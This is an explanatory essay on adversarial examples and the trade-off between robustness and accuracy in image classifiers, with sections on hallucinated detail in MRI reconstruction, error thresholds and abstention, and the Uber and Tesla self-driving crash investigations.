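Other evidence suggests there is room for improvement. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Gilmer and colleagues described a hypothetical set of errors that covered 1% of the digits at an average L2 distance of 6.59 from the digits. Their trained network had a similar error rate, 0.7%, but its nearest errors were only 1.3 away. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) measured concentration on real datasets and also concluded that it is not the only reason existing classifiers are vulnerable. A recent theoretical text, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), treats the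 sphere result as a warning about geometry that does not prove robustness on real images is impossible.

People resist the changes that fool standard networks, which shows that a visual system can resist those particular changes. It doesn't show that people have no adversarial examples of their own, because researchers can't search a person's responses directly, as they can a network's. People have only been tested on pictures aimed at classifiers, which is easier than facing pictures aimed at them. The four classifiers in Reznik and colleagues' study matched people's choices 65% to 72% of the time on pictures aimed at other classifiers, but only about half the time on pictures aimed at the classifier being tested.

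### Why networks remain vulnerable

No theorem rules out a robust classifier for ordinary photographs, but researchers have not trained one. One of the most robust networks that Salvatore and colleagues examined classified only about 71% of CIFAR-10 images correctly under adversarial attack, and CIFAR-10 has ten classes. Higher resolution seems to make the problem worse. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues trained 192 networks on the same images at different resolutions and compared the most robust network at each resolution. The mean squared change needed to make 90% of correct answers wrong was about 6 times smaller at 400 pixels per side than at 64 for food photographs, and more than 20 times smaller for computer-generated pictures.

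They don't identify the cause, but higher resolution alone can't force this loss of robustness. A classifier could first shrink a 400-pixel image to 64 pixels by averaging neighbouring pixels, which never increases the mean squared change. It would then be at least as hard to fool as the 64-pixel classifier, though it would lose the finer detail. The extra vulnerability must therefore come from how the networks use that detail.

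Shafahi and colleagues found something similar when they enlarged handwritten digits by repeating each pixel. Standard networks became easier to fool, although the robustness limit for the best possible classifier did not get worse. The content of the pictures seems to matter more than their size. Digits enlarged to 3,136 pixel values were much harder to attack than CIFAR-10 pictures, which have 3,072, even after adversarial training on both.

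Salvatore and colleagues propose that networks are vulnerable because they accept far too many images as members of each class. They collected images that a network labeled as, for example, a cat with at least 90% probability, and estimated the number of independent directions in which these images varied. For a standard network, the images varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible directions, compared with about 10 for natural pictures of one class. Most of the accepted images look like noise to people. A region that extends in almost every direction passes close to almost every image, so a small change is enough to move an image into it.

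The hypothesis predicts that more robust networks have regions with fewer dimensions, and this held across 18 networks. Even the most robust had about 250 dimensions. In the network with 71% robust accuracy, the regions for a few classes had fewer dimensions, and some of the images it accepted were recognizable as a horse, a dog or a deer. The link between robustness and the number of dimensions is a correlation, so adversarial training might reduce both the number of dimensions and the vulnerability without one causing the other. A direct test would be to train networks to reject the noise images and measure whether their robust accuracy rises.

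## What robustness costs in accuracy and in detail

Adversarially trained networks usually make more mistakes on unaltered images than ordinary networks do. Researchers disagree about whether the extra mistakes come from imperfect training methods or are unavoidable in a robust network. A related problem is that a program reconstructing a picture from incomplete measurements can add detail that was never in the scene.

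### Adversarial training

Ordinary training reduces a network's average loss, which measures how wrong its answers are. Adversarial training instead adjusts the weights θ to reduce the average of the highest loss L that an attacker could cause within a budget ε:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

Here y is the correct label of image x. The program starts with the inner part of the formula, attacking the current network. For each training image, it works out which way to move each pixel value to increase the loss, moves them all a little, and repeats, pulling back any value that goes beyond the budget. It then updates the weights using the altered images and their correct labels. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, used ten steps of 2/255 per image within a budget of 8/255. With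 an attack of that length, each round of training takes about nine times as much computation as usual.

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) trained the same network design on CIFAR-10 with several budgets and tested each network with its training budget.

| Training | Budget | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | tested at 8/255 | 92.20% | 0.00% |
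| Adversarial | 2/255 | 89.64% | 69.92% |
| Adversarial | 4/255 | 86.54% | 57.79% |
| Adversarial | 8/255 | 79.57% | 41.93% |

Mixing unaltered images into the training did not remove the trade-off between standard and robust accuracy. At a budget of 8/255, an even mixture raised standard accuracy to 84.72% but lowered robust accuracy to 37.56%.

How much adversarial training lowers accuracy depends on the task, though. On MNIST's handwritten digits, training with perturbations of up to 0.1 gave a standard accuracy of 99.36%, compared with 99.31% for ordinary training. It clearly improved accuracy when there were only a few training images, probably because the altered copies worked like extra data.

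### One reliable feature and many weak ones

To explain the loss, Tsipras and colleagues invented a task in which no classifier can have high accuracy on both ordinary and adversarially perturbed inputs. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The first feature equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. Each of the other d features is a small number η times y, plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1.

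With 10,000 weak features and η = 0.03, each weak feature has the right sign only 51% of the time. Averaging them reduces the noise to 0.01, so the average has the right sign 99.9% of the time. But an attacker who can change every feature by 2η, or 0.06, can subtract 0.06y from each weak feature, which makes the weak features look exactly as they would under the opposite label. A change of 0.06 is far too small to turn the first feature from +1 into −1.

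With p = 0.95, the first feature is right for 950 of 1,000 inputs and wrong for 50. A classifier with 99% standard accuracy makes 10 mistakes, so it must get at least 40 of those 50 right. Its predictions must therefore match the weak features at least 80% of the time when they disagree with the first feature.

After the attack, the weak features point to the wrong label in the 950 inputs where the first feature is right. The classifier can't distinguish these from ordinary inputs with the opposite label and a wrong first feature, so it still follows the weak features at least 80% of the time and gets at most 190 of the 950 right. In the other 50 inputs, all the features now point to the wrong label. Robust accuracy is therefore at most 19%.

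The general bound follows from two error rates on ordinary inputs. Let u be the classifier's error rate when the first feature is wrong, and v its error rate when the first feature is right. Then

standard error = (1 − p)u + pv

accuracy under this attack = pu + (1 − p)v

If the standard error is at most δ and p is at least 0.5, the accuracy under attack is highest when v is zero and all the errors go into u. This gives u = δ/(1 − p), and so

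robust accuracy ≤ δ × p/(1 − p)

In this task, with p at 0.95, a classifier with 96% standard accuracy can have at most 76% robust accuracy, and one with 100% standard accuracy has zero robust accuracy. A classifier that uses only the first feature gets 95% on both.

The proof covers every possible classifier, regardless of the amount of training data. Even the classifier that achieves the Bayes error is fragile here, because it uses the weak features. These features correspond to the non-robust features that Ilyas and colleagues later found in photographs.

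### Whether real classes are far enough apart

A theorem about an invented task shows that a trade-off can be unavoidable, but photographs may be different. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured how far apart the classes are in four common image collections. In CIFAR-10, any two training pictures from different classes differ by at least 0.212 in some pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. The usual attack changes each value by at most 0.031.

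They then proved that if pictures from different classes are always at least 2r apart, some classifier is right on every picture and under every change of up to r. The classifier picks the class that contains the nearest picture. A change of up to r leaves a picture within r of its own class and at least r from every other class, because the other classes started at least 2r away. For CIFAR-10, r would be 0.106, more than three times the usual limit on the size of a change. The other three collections were also separated widely enough, once the researchers set aside a few duplicates and very noisy pictures.

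This doesn't contradict the theorem of Tsipras and colleagues, because the classes in their task overlap. The noise in the features is bell-shaped and has no limit, so any combination of features can occur with either label. Their attacker can also move each weak feature by the full distance between the two classes' averages, whereas the usual attack on CIFAR-10 moves a picture by about a seventh of the smallest distance between pictures.

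The weakness of the reply is that its classifier needs to know every picture that could belong to each class, while a real system has a limited training set. A new picture of a cat may be just as far from every training picture of a cat as from every training picture of a dog, so wide separation alone doesn't tell the system which it is. Yang and colleagues also accept that measurements on samples don't guarantee perfect accuracy on all the pictures that might occur. They argue that close pairs from different classes must be rare, since they found none when they compared the test pictures with the training pictures.

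Their experiments suggest that robust networks lose more accuracy than ordinary ones when moving from training pictures to new ones. They used TRADES, a form of adversarial training that also penalizes a network for changing its answer under attack. On CIFAR-10, one TRADES network scored 98.93% on unaltered training pictures but 84.46% on unaltered test pictures. This gap was 14.5 points, compared with 6.2 for an ordinarily trained network. When the pictures were attacked, the TRADES network's gap was 42.7 points.

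A standard remedy for such gaps is dropout, which randomly switches off some of the network's units during training. On photographs of house numbers, dropout raised a TRADES network's standard accuracy from 91.85% to 94.10% and its robust accuracy from 54.37% to 62.41%. Ordinary training with dropout reached a standard accuracy of 96.66%, so dropout removed about half of the TRADES network's shortfall in standard accuracy, and at least that part of the shortfall came from the training method.

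### Small attacks, winding boundaries and unlimited data

Three papers from autumn 2026 study classes that overlap. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, compare the best robust classifier for two classes with the Bayes classifier, which achieves the Bayes error. They allow any boundary between the classes. Within any bounded region, the two classifiers' boundaries are at most Cε apart if the Bayes boundary is smooth, and at most C√ε apart if it has corners. C depends on the data but not on the budget ε. If C were 1 and the budget 0.01, these limits would be 0.01 and 0.1.

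These are limits on distance, and the loss of accuracy can be much smaller. If each input is a number spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the probability of "cat" equals that number, the best boundary is at 0.5. Moving it to 0.55 raises the error rate by only 0.25 percentage points, because inputs between the two are almost as likely not to be cats as to be cats.

Morris and colleagues attribute earlier impossibility results to model classes that are too simple, and they describe the theorem of Tsipras and colleagues as one about linear classifiers. Its proof actually covers every classifier, so richer models can't be what reconciles the two results. The size of the attack can. In the invented task with η = 0.03, an attacker with a budget of 0.003 barely affects the average of the weak features, which still has the right sign 99.7% of the time. At a budget of 0.03 this falls to 50%, and at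 0.06 to 0.1%. The new guarantee is useful when the attack is small compared with the features that separate the classes. The trade-off appears when the attack is large enough to reverse them. (The invented task also breaks an assumption of the new theorem, because its first feature takes only two values, while the theorem requires probabilities that vary continuously.)

For a classifier trained on a limited number of examples, the guarantee requires at least roughly ε^(−1.5d) examples, where d is the number of values in an input. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values, so a budget of ε = 0.1 would require about 10^4,608 pictures. The theorem therefore describes what a robust classifier could be, but offers little reassurance about the classifiers engineers can train.

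Limited data creates a conflict of its own. Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, derive minimax rates. A minimax rate describes how fast the error can fall as the number of examples n grows, if one method has to cope with the worst problem in a whole family. They measure error as the excess over the Bayes error. Under attack, the excess is between half and all of the following sum:

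ordinary excess error + share of inputs whose answer the attack can change

The second term penalizes winding decision boundaries because more inputs lie close to them. Where the correct label switches back and forth over short distances, a classifier can follow every turn and be vulnerable to small changes in nearby inputs, or it can use a smoother boundary and misclassify some unaltered inputs.

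For a range of attack sizes, no classifier can reduce its excess error at the best possible rate both on ordinary inputs and under attack. In the paper's example, each input is a single number and the attack has size n^(−1/2), where n is the number of training examples. A method that only has to be robust can reduce its excess error under attack at the rate n^(−3/8). If the method must also achieve the best rate on ordinary inputs, n^(−1/2), its rate under attack slows to n^(−1/3). With a million examples, and ignoring constant factors, the excess error under attack is about 0.6% for the first method and 1% for the second.

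The conflict in this example is mild. The ratio between the two errors grows as n^(1/24), so it would take 10^24 examples to reach a factor of ten. The result is compatible with that of Morris and colleagues, who fix one pair of classes and let the attack shrink, whereas Zhang and colleagues look for the worst case in a family that includes boundaries with ever finer turns.

Unlimited data doesn't always remove the trade-off either. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (Kumano, 2026) studies a simplified transformer that uses labelled examples of a new task to classify another input, without changing its weights. Each task has two classes with bell-shaped distributions. After enough adversarial training on other tasks, the model approaches the lowest possible robust error on new ones. But it can still lose standard accuracy,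 even with infinitely many training tasks and examples.

The formula for the best robust classifier explains why. When the features vary independently, the weight of each feature is

weight = mean / (variance + τ)

where the mean is the feature's average value in the positive class (the negative class has the opposite average). The number τ is zero without an attack and grows with the budget. Say that one feature has a mean of 1 and a variance of 1, and another has a mean of 0.1 and a variance of 0.01. Without an attack, the weights are 1 and 10, so the classifier relies heavily on the faint but steady second feature, and it is right 92% of the time. An attack with an L2 budget of 0.51 makes τ equal to 1, which changes the best weights to 0.5 and 0.1. The new classifier has a standard accuracy of 85% and a robust accuracy of 69%. The old one would be right only about 1% of the time under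 the same attack.

If every feature had the same variance, adding τ would shrink all the weights by the same factor. The answers would stay the same, so robustness would not reduce accuracy. Overlapping classes therefore don't guarantee a trade-off, even in this simple setting. The trade-off arises when some of the accuracy depends on features that have low variance but carry a weak signal.

Kumano also tested ordinary transformers with six layers on pairs of classes from real image collections. On Caltech-256, adversarial training raised robust accuracy from 23.8% to 62.4% and lowered standard accuracy from 78.0% to 74.6%. On Tiny ImageNet, standard accuracy fell further, from 77.4% to 67.0%.

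Nobody knows which of these assumptions best describes photographs. If the classes are as well separated as the samples Yang and colleagues measured, the trade-off on those collections comes from limitations in training and data. If the classes overlap, some accuracy may be lost whatever the method, and the amount will depend on how much accuracy comes from features the attacker can reverse.

### What robust networks achieve

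For several years, researchers improved robust accuracy mainly by using larger networks and more training images. In 2024, Bartoldson and colleagues asked how far this could go. They trained networks of eight sizes on up to 100 million computer-generated pictures in the style of CIFAR-10, and fitted a formula of this form to the results:

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

N is the number of weights, D is the number of training pictures, and E is the loss that remains however large N and D become. A network trained according to the formula, on 500 million pictures, reached a standard accuracy of 93.68% and a robust accuracy of 73.71%, about three points above the previous record.

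The formula also predicted that robust accuracy would level off near 90%. Reaching that level would take about 10^30 calculations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips of the time. This is a long extrapolation, since all the paper's experiments together used only a little over 10^22 calculations.

To find out why accuracy would level off below 100%, three members of the team looked at the 2,629 altered pictures that had fooled their best network. Assuming people would get all the other pictures right, their average accuracy on the full set was 90.46%, close to the predicted limit. With help from GPT-4's answers, the team judged that 727 of the pictures no longer fitted their labels. In some of these the object had become unrecognizable, and in 39% the network and most of the people chose the same wrong class.

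Three colleagues are a tiny sample, and the match between 90.46% and the predicted limit may be partly luck. The altered pictures are stronger evidence, because perturbations of up to 8/255 sometimes change what a picture shows. Excluding the pictures whose content had changed raised the network's robust accuracy to 79.49% and the human average to 96.46%.

Liu (2026), in *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms*, warns that different definitions of robustness can make compatible claims seem contradictory. The standard tests compare a network's answer with the picture's original label. If the picture has been altered so much that it now looks like a deer, the tests count "deer" as an error, even though people would give the same answer. The nearest-class classifier of Yang and colleagues would pass such a test by giving the original label,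 which people would reject.

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 robust networks with ordinarily trained ones. The robust networks come from RobustBench, a public ranking based on testing each network with a standard set of four attacks. For each collection, the table shows the most robust network in this July 2026 comparison and the best ordinary network.

| | Budget | Best ordinary network, standard accuracy | Most robust network, standard accuracy | Most robust network, robust accuracy |
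|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 99.50% | 93.6% | 75.28% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 91.00% | 78.80% | 62.12% |

On 10,000 unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures, the best ordinary network would make 50 mistakes and the most robust one would make 640. The most robust network has a robust accuracy of 75.28%, less than two points above Bartoldson and colleagues' 2024 result. The ranking has no CIFAR-10 entries after 2024.

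These gaps overstate how much accuracy is lost to robustness itself, because the best ordinary networks also have better designs. When Bunzel compared robust networks with ordinary ones of the same or a similar design, the average gap was 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet. The gap is smaller for the best robust networks. Bartoldson and colleagues' robust network is only about two points less accurate than ordinary networks of the same kind, which reach about 95% to 96%. But the robust network learned from hundreds of millions of extra pictures, which might have helped an ordinary network too.

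One robust ImageNet network beat its ordinary counterpart by 0.39 points. The ordinary networks in that comparison used their original training recipes instead of later, improved ones, so the result may reflect better training in general rather than robustness. On CIFAR-10, the robust system closest to the best ordinary network is MixedNUTS, which combines a robust classifier with an ordinary one and trails by 4.27 points.

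### Two scans with almost the same readings

When a program produces images, making it more stable can make the images less detailed. A magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scanner would need several hours to take every measurement for a full image. Patients usually spend only minutes inside, so software has to fill in what the scanner didn't measure. Many newer programs do this with networks trained on past scans, so the missing detail comes from a prior. *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations* (2026) shows two earlier cases in which this went wrong. One program added a fold to an image of a brain, and another erased the signs of a torn meniscus, a piece of cartilage in the knee.

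Gottschling and colleagues explain such errors in *The troublesome kernel* (2020). The kernel of a measuring process is the set of changes to an image that leave the readings the same. If two images differ only by such a change, no program can use the readings to tell them apart. Problems also arise when the difference is close to the kernel, because the readings are then almost the same.

Suppose two knee images are identical except for a small tear. They differ by 1 unit over the whole image, but their readings differ by only 0.01. A program that reconstructs both correctly must magnify that difference in the readings by a factor of 100. Noise of 0.01 in the readings can then add a tear to the image of a healthy knee or remove a real one from the image of an injured knee.

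A more stable program might magnify any change by at most a factor of 10, so its two reconstructions would be at most 0.1 apart. Because the true images are 1 apart, the two errors must add up to at least 0.9, and at least one reconstruction must be wrong by 0.45 or more. The program is more stable because it makes a healthy knee and a torn one look more alike.

This accuracy-stability trade-off applies to any reconstruction method whose output varies continuously with the readings, however well it is trained. The unstable readings fill a whole region around the original ones. Unlike the trade-off in classification, this limit comes from the scanner, and taking more measurements can remove it. A prior can also help if it correctly rules out one of the two images, but a program that has learned that such tears never happen will miss a tear in a patient who has one.

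### Realistic or close to the truth

Even a stable program has to choose between two kinds of quality. In *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff* (2017), Blau and Michaeli distinguish distortion, the average difference between a reconstruction and the true image, from perceptual quality, which is how closely the reconstructions as a group resemble real images. They define the best realism available at each level of distortion:

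P(D) = min d(p_X, p_X̂), subject to E[Δ(X, X̂)] ≤ D

X is the true image and X̂ is the reconstruction. Δ measures the distortion of a single reconstruction, and d measures how much the distribution of reconstructions differs from that of true images. A lower P therefore means more realistic reconstructions.

P can only stay the same or rise as the permitted distortion D falls. *An Introduction to Neural Data Compression* (2022) explains that a stricter limit leaves fewer methods to choose from. More surprisingly, the method with the lowest distortion generally doesn't produce realistic images, unless the measurements determine the image completely. This trade-off exists for every measure of distortion, though it tends to be milder for measures that compare the meaning of images.

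The grey surfaces from the discussion of Bayes' rule are an example of this. Their true reflectances had a standard deviation of 0.15, but the estimates with the lowest average squared error had a standard deviation of only 0.09. Anyone who saw many of these estimates together could tell that they were too uniform to be real surfaces. Stretching them away from the mean until their standard deviation is 0.15 makes them look right as a group but raises the root-mean-square error from 0.120 to 0.134.

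The trade-off between accuracy and realism is worst at the two ends. Raising the standard deviation from 0.09 to 0.10 increases the error by only 0.0004, while raising it from 0.14 to 0.15 increases the error by about 0.004. An engineer who already has a very accurate method must therefore give up a lot of realism for a tiny further gain in accuracy.

In a photograph, overly uniform estimates appear as blur. If an edge could be in either of two places, averaging the two produces a soft edge that is slightly wrong everywhere. A realistic reconstruction has to put a sharp edge in one place, which will sometimes be the wrong one. *An Overview of Rate-Distortion-Perception Theory* (2026) describes how researchers extended this tradeoff between accuracy and realism to image compression, where file size is a third quantity to balance.

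### Invented detail in brain scans

Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues (2026), in *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems*, cite a clinical study of Deep Resolve Boost, a program that reconstructs MRI scans from shortened measurements. Image quality was good or fair in 94.5% of cases, and in 95.7% of the scan sequences it was at least as good as in a standard scan. But 84.8% of the accelerated sequences contained new artifacts, often in the brainstem and the deep grey matter.

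In two patients, new marks in the temporal lobes could have been mistaken for signs of disease, but other images from the same examinations confirmed that there were no lesions. The images with these marks had less noise than the standard ones and looked slightly better overall, so a doctor would have had little reason to distrust them.

An artifact can be a harmless streak or smear, so the 84.8% figure is not a rate of invented lesions. The study compared a full scan with a shortened scan processed by the program, so some artifacts may come from the missing measurements rather than the network.

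Iagaru and colleagues prove a limit on how large an invented detail can be. The limit applies to every program whose images are realistic and agree with the scanner's readings to within the noise. It is the greatest difference between any two realistic images that could have produced the same readings, so it depends on the scanner, the noise and the set of realistic images. If the most different pair differs by 0.2 in brightness at one spot and nowhere else, no such program can invent a spot that adds more than 0.2 in brightness.

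They also prove that small invented details are unavoidable if a program is too stable, or if it agrees with the readings but produces almost the same picture every time. In the example, suppose the spot is absent in one image and has a brightness of 0.2 in the other. A program that always gives the same answer for those readings will be wrong by at least 0.1 for one of them.

The paper includes algorithms that estimate these limits for a particular scan without knowing the true image, and it tests them on MRI scans and satellite pictures. A hospital could use such an estimate to decide whether a shortened scan can reliably show a lesion of a given size. But the algorithms usually use a collection of examples to represent the realistic images. If no patient in the collection has a certain rare lesion, the algorithm may treat an ambiguous scan as unambiguous and make the estimated limit too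 low.

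## When accepting errors is the better design

A hospital that knows its shortened MRI scans can hide a small lesion still has to decide whether to use them. Whether an error rate is acceptable depends on what harm or expense the errors cause, who bears it, and what would happen without the system. This is a separate question from whether the errors are avoidable, which depends on what the input contains and which answers the system may give. A car park that only counts arrivals can accept misread number plates even if better design would prevent them. When errors are unavoidable and unacceptable, the designer should add another sensor or leave the job to a person.

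### Misses and false alarms

Suppose a car's detector scores 10,000 stretches of road, 100 of which contain an obstacle, and the car brakes if the score is above a threshold. Scores for empty road follow a bell-shaped curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and scores for obstacles follow a curve of the same shape and width with a mean of 3. The curves overlap, so every threshold produces both misses and false alarms.

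The car should brake when driving on has the higher expected cost. An obstacle is exp(3t − 4.5) times as likely as empty road to produce a score of t, but empty stretches are 99 times as common. Setting the two expected costs equal gives the best threshold:

t = 1.5 + (1/3) × ln(99 × cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

The table shows the average results for two cost ratios. The last column counts a false alarm as 1 and a miss as 100.

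| Threshold chosen for | t | Misses | False alarms | All errors | Cost if a miss costs 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal costs | 3.03 | 51.3 | 12.0 | 63.3 | about 5,140 |
| A miss that costs 100 times as much | 1.50 | 6.6 | 665.7 | 672.3 | about 1,330 |

If a miss and a false alarm are equally harmful, the best threshold gives about 51 misses and 12 false alarms. If a miss is 100 times as harmful, the best threshold gives about 7 misses and 670 false alarms. In that case, the second threshold produces more than ten times as many errors as the first but only about a quarter of the total harm.

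The cautious setting scores poorly on accuracy, the usual measure. It is right about 93% of the time, while a car that never braked would be right 99% of the time and hit all 100 obstacles. Only about one in eight of the cautious setting's alarms is real, so passengers would probably think the car was broken.

The ratio of 100 is invented, and no calculation can determine the real one. Someone has to decide how many needless stops are worth one avoided collision, and the answer changes if a lorry is following close behind.

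### Handing over doubtful cases

A system can also decline to answer, which researchers call abstention. The engineer C. K. Chow worked out when it should do so while studying machines that read printed characters. If a wrong answer costs 1 and declining costs c, then under Chow's rule the system answers only when

max p(y | x) ≥ 1 − c

The left side is the probability of the best answer, so answering has an expected loss of 1 minus that probability. Suppose a wrong toll bill costs $20 to sort out and a clerk's check costs $1. Then c is 0.05, and the camera should answer only if it is at least 95% sure. For the muddy plate with a 70% chance of a B, answering would cost $6 on average, so the $1 check is the better choice.

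The same reasoning works when misses and false alarms have different costs. Suppose the car in the detection example can hand over to a person at half the cost of a false alarm. It should drive on if the probability of an obstacle is below 0.5%, brake if it is above 50%, and hand over in between. It hands over about 1,050 of the 10,000 cases, including 47 with an obstacle. In the cases it handles itself, it makes about 4 misses and 12 false alarms. If the person gets every case right, the total cost falls from 1,330 to about 950.

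That saving disappears if the person misses just four of the 47 obstacles. If the person misses half of them, the cost rises to about 3,300, and the car would have done much better alone.

Chow's rule also needs trustworthy probabilities, and a network's own probabilities are often wrong. Conformal prediction, which the computer scientist Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed, gives a guarantee without them. Instead of a single answer, the system returns a set of answers. To build a system whose sets contain the right answer at least 90% of the time, an engineer could proceed as follows:

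1. Take 999 labelled images that the network did not see in training.
2. Score each one by how little probability the network gave the right label, so that a label with probability 0.7 scores 0.3.
3. Sort the scores and find the 900th smallest. Suppose it is 0.8.
4. For a new image, return every label that scores 0.8 or less, which here means every label with a probability of at least 0.2.

The muddy plate would get the set "B or 8". The proof takes one step. If the new image comes from the same source as the other 999, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 900. This holds even for a bad network, but its sets will be too long to be useful.

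The guarantee applies to the average over all images, so coverage can be much lower for some kinds of image. If 90% of the images are daytime scenes with 95% coverage and the rest are night scenes with 45% coverage, the average is still 90%. In the detection example, a system that always returned the single answer "empty" would have 99% coverage and miss every obstacle. The engineer can fix this by calibrating on obstacles separately, given enough pictures of them. But the guarantee doesn't hold for a delivery robot whose threshold was set in Seville and which now works in snow in Oslo, because the new images come from a different source.

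### Two sensors

Adding a second sensor can reduce errors far more than moving a threshold. If two sensors each miss 1 obstacle in 1,000 and fail independently, both miss the same obstacle once in a million. Now suppose that a tenth of each sensor's failures have a shared cause, such as fog, that blinds both at once. The shared failures alone happen at a rate of

0.1 × 1/1,000 = 1/10,000

The joint failure rate is therefore about 100 times the independent figure. Halving the failures that the sensors share would halve the joint rate, but halving the others would make almost no difference. A third sensor wouldn't help much either if the fog blinds it too. Designers should prefer sensors that fail in different conditions, even if each is slightly worse by itself.

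A designer who uses two sensors must also choose again between misses and false alarms. If each sensor raises a false alarm on 1% of empty stretches of road, independently of the other, a car that brakes when either detects something will brake needlessly on about 2% of them. A car that waits until both agree will hardly ever brake needlessly, but it will miss about 2 obstacles in 1,000 instead of 1.

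### The 2018 Uber crash

On 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had converted for self-driving tests killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across the road at night, away from any crosswalk. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's recorded data.

The car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 44 miles per hour. The software first classified her as a vehicle, then switched several times between vehicle, unknown object and bicycle. Whenever the label changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it repeatedly treated her as standing still or as moving along the next lane. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

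The software recognized an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact, and then suppressed braking for one second. Uber told investigators it had added this delay because of concerns about false alarms. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the human operator time to take over, but the software did not alert the operator when the delay began. When the delay ended, the car couldn't avoid the collision within its braking limits, and Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to soften an impact. So it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown, and it hit the pedestrian at 39 miles per hour.

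Uber had some reason to worry about false alarms, because a car that brakes for nothing may be hit from behind. Other vehicles had rear-ended its test cars 25 times in the previous 18 months, though not necessarily after needless braking. Streetsblog USA (2018) cites anonymous company sources who said Uber had also made emergency braking less sensitive to unidentified objects.

The recorded speeds give a rough estimate of how much the delay mattered. Braking at 7 metres per second squared, the most the software allowed, from the moment it detected the emergency would have cut the impact speed to about 18 miles per hour. But the software also limited how quickly braking could build up, and within that limit the car would still have hit her at more than 30 miles per hour. Removing the delay alone would have helped only a little. Tracking her movement would have helped much more, because the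 car had more than five seconds to slow down.

Uber's design relied on the operator to handle doubtful cases. She was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce the impact, but it also described her distraction as a typical effect of automation and blamed Uber for failing to guard against it. In the invented handover example, the arrangement is worthwhile only if the person catches about 92% of the obstacles, which can't be expected of someone who looks away for a third of the drive.

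The car also had Volvo's own emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo and Uber considered the two systems incompatible, because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no mechanism for prioritizing conflicting commands. Uber therefore removed a backup while testing a system that it expected to make mistakes. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. Its system avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, and Volvo was testing its own product, so 17 out of 20 is probably optimistic.

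### How much risk may remain

ISO 21448, an international standard from 2022, covers hazards that arise when nothing in the vehicle is broken, such as when low sun dazzles a working camera. It allows some risk to remain but doesn't set a numerical limit. Manufacturers have to look for driving situations that their system handles dangerously, including ones nobody has thought of yet, and reduce the risk until it meets a criterion they have stated and justified.

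Showing that a system meets such a criterion is hard when accidents are rare. If fatal crashes happen at random at a rate r per mile, the chance of none in m miles is exp(−rm), which falls to 5% when rm is 3. On US roads, roughly one person dies for every 100 million miles driven. A company would therefore need about 300 million miles without a death to be 95% confident that its cars have a lower death rate, and a major change to the software would arguably restart the count.

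*Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), from the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, records that Tesla put a small number of Cybercabs into commercial service in Austin, Texas, on 3 September 2026. NHTSA estimates the total number of these cars at 1,000. They have no pedals or steering wheel, so they can't hand a doubtful case to someone in the driver's seat. If all 1,000 drove 50,000 miles a year, they would take six years to reach a combined 300 million miles.

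Published crash counts can't fill this gap. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla's record month*, reports a record 236 crashes involving Tesla's driver-assistance systems in July 2026, four of them fatal. Without the number of miles driven, this count doesn't measure risk, because a growing fleet can have more crashes while each car becomes safer. Reassuring figures can't fill the gap either. Tesla says that Full Self-Driving (FSD), which steers and brakes while a driver supervises, is 10 times safer than humans (Carscoops, *Tesla Says FSD Is 10 Times Safer Than Humans, Senators Want Proof*, 2026).

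In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA asks Tesla for the monthly mileage in each driving mode, which would allow the counts to be converted into rates. The rates would still need careful comparison, because drivers may use FSD mostly on easy roads and the supervising driver prevents some of the crashes that the software alone would cause.

### Cameras in glare and fog

The letter is part of an investigation into what FSD does when its cameras can't see. Tesla began removing radar in mid-2021, and FSD now relies entirely on cameras. Tesla added software meant to detect a degraded view and warn the driver, which is a form of abstention. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal, in conditions such as glare, fog and airborne dust. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, FSD did not detect the poor visibility, or did not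 warn the driver until immediately before impact.

These crashes combine the weaknesses of abstention and of shared failures. If a car uses the same cameras to drive and to judge how well it can see, glare can hide an obstacle without the car detecting that its view is blocked. The car then continues with high confidence, and the driver has no reason to take over. A radar would probably fail at different times, since fog and glare affect it much less. Tesla had evidently considered this, because it gave the regulator an internal document called "Radar Saves Us". In its letter, the regulator demands all the material behind that document. It also asks which kinds of poor visibility the system can't recognize, and how long the system takes to alert the driver after detecting a problem.

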